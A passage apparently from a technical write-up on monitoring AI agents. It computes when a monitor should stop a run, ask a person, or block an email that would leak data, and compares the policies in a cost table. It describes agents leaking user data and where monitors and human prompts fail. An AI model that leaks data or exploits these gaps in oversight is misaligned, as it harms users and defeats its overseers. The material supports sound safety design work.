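The calculation changes if the monitor can intervene again later. Suppose a last-moment gate stops 95% of the leaks that reach it. If the monitor lets a risky run continue at an early step, the expected loss from a leak falls from 2,000 minutes to 100. The threshold for stopping the run early rises from 2.4% to 33% (50/150), and the threshold for asking rises from 0.14% to 2.8% (2/72).

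Suppose that 20 of 1,020 runs would leak data. An early forecast flags 18 of them, along with 200 of the 1,000 safe runs. The risk among the flagged runs is 18/218, or 8.3%, which is high enough to justify asking a question but far too low to justify stopping the run. The risk among the 802 unflagged runs is 0.25%, so the monitor leaves them alone. When the agent proposes the email, the gate decides again, with its threshold at 2.4%, and wrongly blocks 10 safe runs.

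| Policy | Needless interventions | Expected leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 20 | 40,000 min |
| Stop early | 200 stops | 2 | 14,000 min |
| Ask early | 200 questions | 7.4 | 15,200 min |
| Block late | 10 blocks | 1 | 2,500 min |
| Ask early and block late | 200 questions, 10 blocks | 0.37 | 1,640 min |

The late gate provides most of the benefit. Adding the early question is worthwhile only if a leak is worse than losing about 635 minutes, because the early question prevents 0.63 leaks but wastes 400 minutes when it is asked needlessly. The example also assumes that the gate catches the same share of leaks with the early question as without it. If the gate tends to miss the same cases that users overlook, the questions help less.

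People must also take the questions seriously. Only about one in 12 is justified here, and users who approve nearly every prompt may soon dismiss them. With these figures, asking does more harm than good if fewer than about 22% of the justified questions prevent a leak. The questions must also arrive early enough to be answered, and a reviewer who needs half an hour is too slow if the email will be sent in two minutes. Where no person can respond in time, the monitor can put the warning into the agent's context instead, as in ProbGuard's household test, where re-prompting reduced the number of completed tasks far less than halting did.

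Without a gate, the monitor should stop the run early and accept 200 needless stops, although its forecast is no more accurate than before. At the same forecast risk of 8.3%, stopping the run loses 46 minutes on average, while asking loses 51 because three in ten of the leaks still happen.
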